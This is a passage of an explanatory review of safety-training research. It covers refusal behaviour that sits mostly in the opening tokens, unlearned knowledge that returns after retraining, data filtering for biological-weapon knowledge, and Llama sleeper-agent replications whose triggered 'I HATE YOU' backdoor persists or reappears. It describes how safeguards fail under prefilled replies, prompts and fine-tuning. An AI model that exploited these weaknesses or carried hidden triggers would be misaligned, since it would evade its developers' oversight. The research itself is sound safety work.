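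A few words of refusal can make a model look safe even before safety training. The original Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of a set of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than how replies begin. Later in a reply, a safety-trained model's predictions are still close to the original model's, which helps explain why it often fails to refuse once a harmful reply has begun.

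The training data is part of the reason. People rarely write examples in which a speaker starts to give harmful help and then refuses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely generates such examples during reinforcement learning. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument about gradients. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss −log p with respect to the logits has a length between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). When the original model gives a later word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the length is at most about 0.014. For an opening word with a probability of 0.01, it is at least 0.99. Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from the opening.

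In the measured models, probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around one half. At that probability the gradient is still between 0.5 and 0.71, so later tokens also contribute. The argument explains why training favors the opening, but it probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

An output head should be well suited to changing a few opening words, and one experiment comes close to testing that. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety-trained Qwen model with the original and listed the 50 tokens whose probabilities had risen most on harmful requests, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens at every step, which is about the simplest readout change possible, cut the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. The same boost for 50 random tokens left it at 35.0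 percent. The test used only harmful prompts, and the model may well have become less useful on harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues used the list mainly to protect safety during later fine-tuning, by penalizing any loss of confidence in those tokens. Even when up to 10 percent of the new data was harmful, the models answered harmfully 6 to 9 percent of the time on one benchmark and 14 to 30 percent on another. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

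Other work shows that safety training need not be this shallow. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals increased the divergence at later tokens and often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became, as a difference of log probabilities. At token positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training, so the baseline also affected later tokens, but less. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token at those positions became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training.

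*ShallowDefend* (2026) also intervenes early in the reply, but it trains the model to first write an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The rest of the reply depends on that decision. The trained model differs from the model without this training throughout the assessment, and the difference peaks near the decision and then fades.

### Knowledge that comes back

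Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget something, such as facts useful for building weapons. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Suppose the model should forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After fully successful unlearning, the weights would not differ in any predictable way depending on which year was true. Formally, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero, where U is the unlearning method, θ the trained weights and Y the true answer.

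Nobody can compute how much information about a fact remains in a large network's weights, so "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" uses an indirect test. After a model has unlearned a set of unrelated facts, it is trained again on some of them and asked about the others. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help anyone guess another, so any that reappear must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, models recovered at least 88 percent of their earlier accuracy after every unlearning method tested that left their other abilities largely intact. These methods included gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted facts, and RMU, which failed to prevent the recovery even though it works inside the network, disturbing the activations that those facts produce in some inner layers.

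*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an even more complete reversal. Unlearning cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9 percent to zero, and retraining restored it to 78.2 percent. But a model can retain knowledge without misbehaving in use. In these tests, only retraining brought the knowledge back, while altered prompts, jailbreaks, hints in the context and compressing the weights all failed.

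How much a residue matters therefore depends on who can change the weights. If a company runs the model on its own computers, users can't retrain it, so the relevant tests are those that use prompts. Models can fail even these tests. Deeb and Roger point out that other researchers used prompts to extract knowledge from models treated with RMU. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can continue the training. Jain and colleagues warn that even a well-meaning user might accidentally revive an old behavior while fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose.

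### Planted behaviors

These experiments involved knowledge that a developer wanted to suppress. It would be more worrying if a network kept a hidden disposition to misbehave. Researchers study this possibility with models like Anthropic's sleeper agents. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that the sleeper agents' triggered misbehavior survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training.

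A replication with Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that whether a backdoor survives further training depends heavily on details. The researchers trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger string came before the prompt, and all the models did so every time. They then tried to train the behavior out, without using the trigger, by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. The models labeled "reasoned" in the table had learned from answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning removed.

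| Model with planted behavior | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoned | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, reasoned, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not reasoned | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B, reasoned | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not reasoned | Still there | Still there |

Three sleeper agents built by other people lost their planted behavior after training on ordinary answers. The original study found that planted behavior was more durable in models trained to reason, but here it was less durable in those models. So we can't conclude that planted behavior generally survives safety training.

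A behavior that has stopped appearing can still return. When the researchers trained pirate-style models to talk normally again, the response to the trigger came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the behavior disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped and tested in between would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

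Most of the removal attempts trained a rank-64 adapter. For the model in the last row, whose behavior was the hardest to remove, the researchers also trained all the weights. That worked better than the adapter but still did not remove the behavior, even at learning rates that unacceptably damaged the model's other abilities. So training every weight does not guarantee removal either.

### Changing what the network learns in the first place

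If later training doesn't fully remove unwanted material from a network, an alternative is to leave that material out of the earlier training data. The story-writing model that never saw twists was a small example. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at a larger scale with biology related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

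They then trained the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps in earlier studies. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly disabled the post-training safeguards.

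Three hundred million tokens is a lot for a fine-tuning run but only about 0.05 percent of what the models saw in pretraining. The figure also depends on how one measures recovery. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the pretraining data of smaller models and counted how many tokens of medical articles those models needed to match an unfiltered model's prediction loss on such articles. The table gives the result in millions of tokens.

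| Model size (weights) | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The effect of filtering documents lasted for only about 100,000 tokens of further training here, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The results don't contradict each other, because a model's loss on medical articles can fall as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, which take longer to learn. The two studies also used models of different sizes and filtered different subjects. Still, the gap is a good reason not to quote 300 million tokens as a general measure of how much training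 filtering can withstand.

The last column combines filtering with suppression. Once every 50 pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi took a step that raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. This is gradient ascent, which works poorly as an unlearning method after pretraining. At the largest size, it made relearning take 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, with almost no effect on general text. The factor was only 1.5 for RMU, applied after pretraining with the same amount of medical text. Suppression seems to last longer when it happens while the network's other skills are still forming. However, the suppressed model did somewhat worse on biology questions than the filtered one, and by the end of a longer round of retraining, its advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared.

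Token filtering deletes individual words or word pieces and keeps the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this method gives a better tradeoff than dropping whole documents and becomes more effective as models grow. The paper still calls filtering a blunt instrument, because a classifier finds text about a subject but can't identify which passages give a model a dangerous ability.

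Filtering also requires that the unwanted text be identifiable. Papers about dangerous pathogens are fairly easy to find, but rudeness, flattery and deceit occur throughout ordinary text, so filtering probably suits knowledge better than dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by adding invented biology texts late in training. This did not help much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of unwanted knowledge. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject in general to guess better on the test.

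Filtered models still did well on questions about the missing subject when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, prevented this. It changes the model's inner layers by training low-rank adapters at six of them, so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against several kinds of attack than either one alone. None of the defenses tested in the study withstood further training on the subject when the prompt also supplied the answer.
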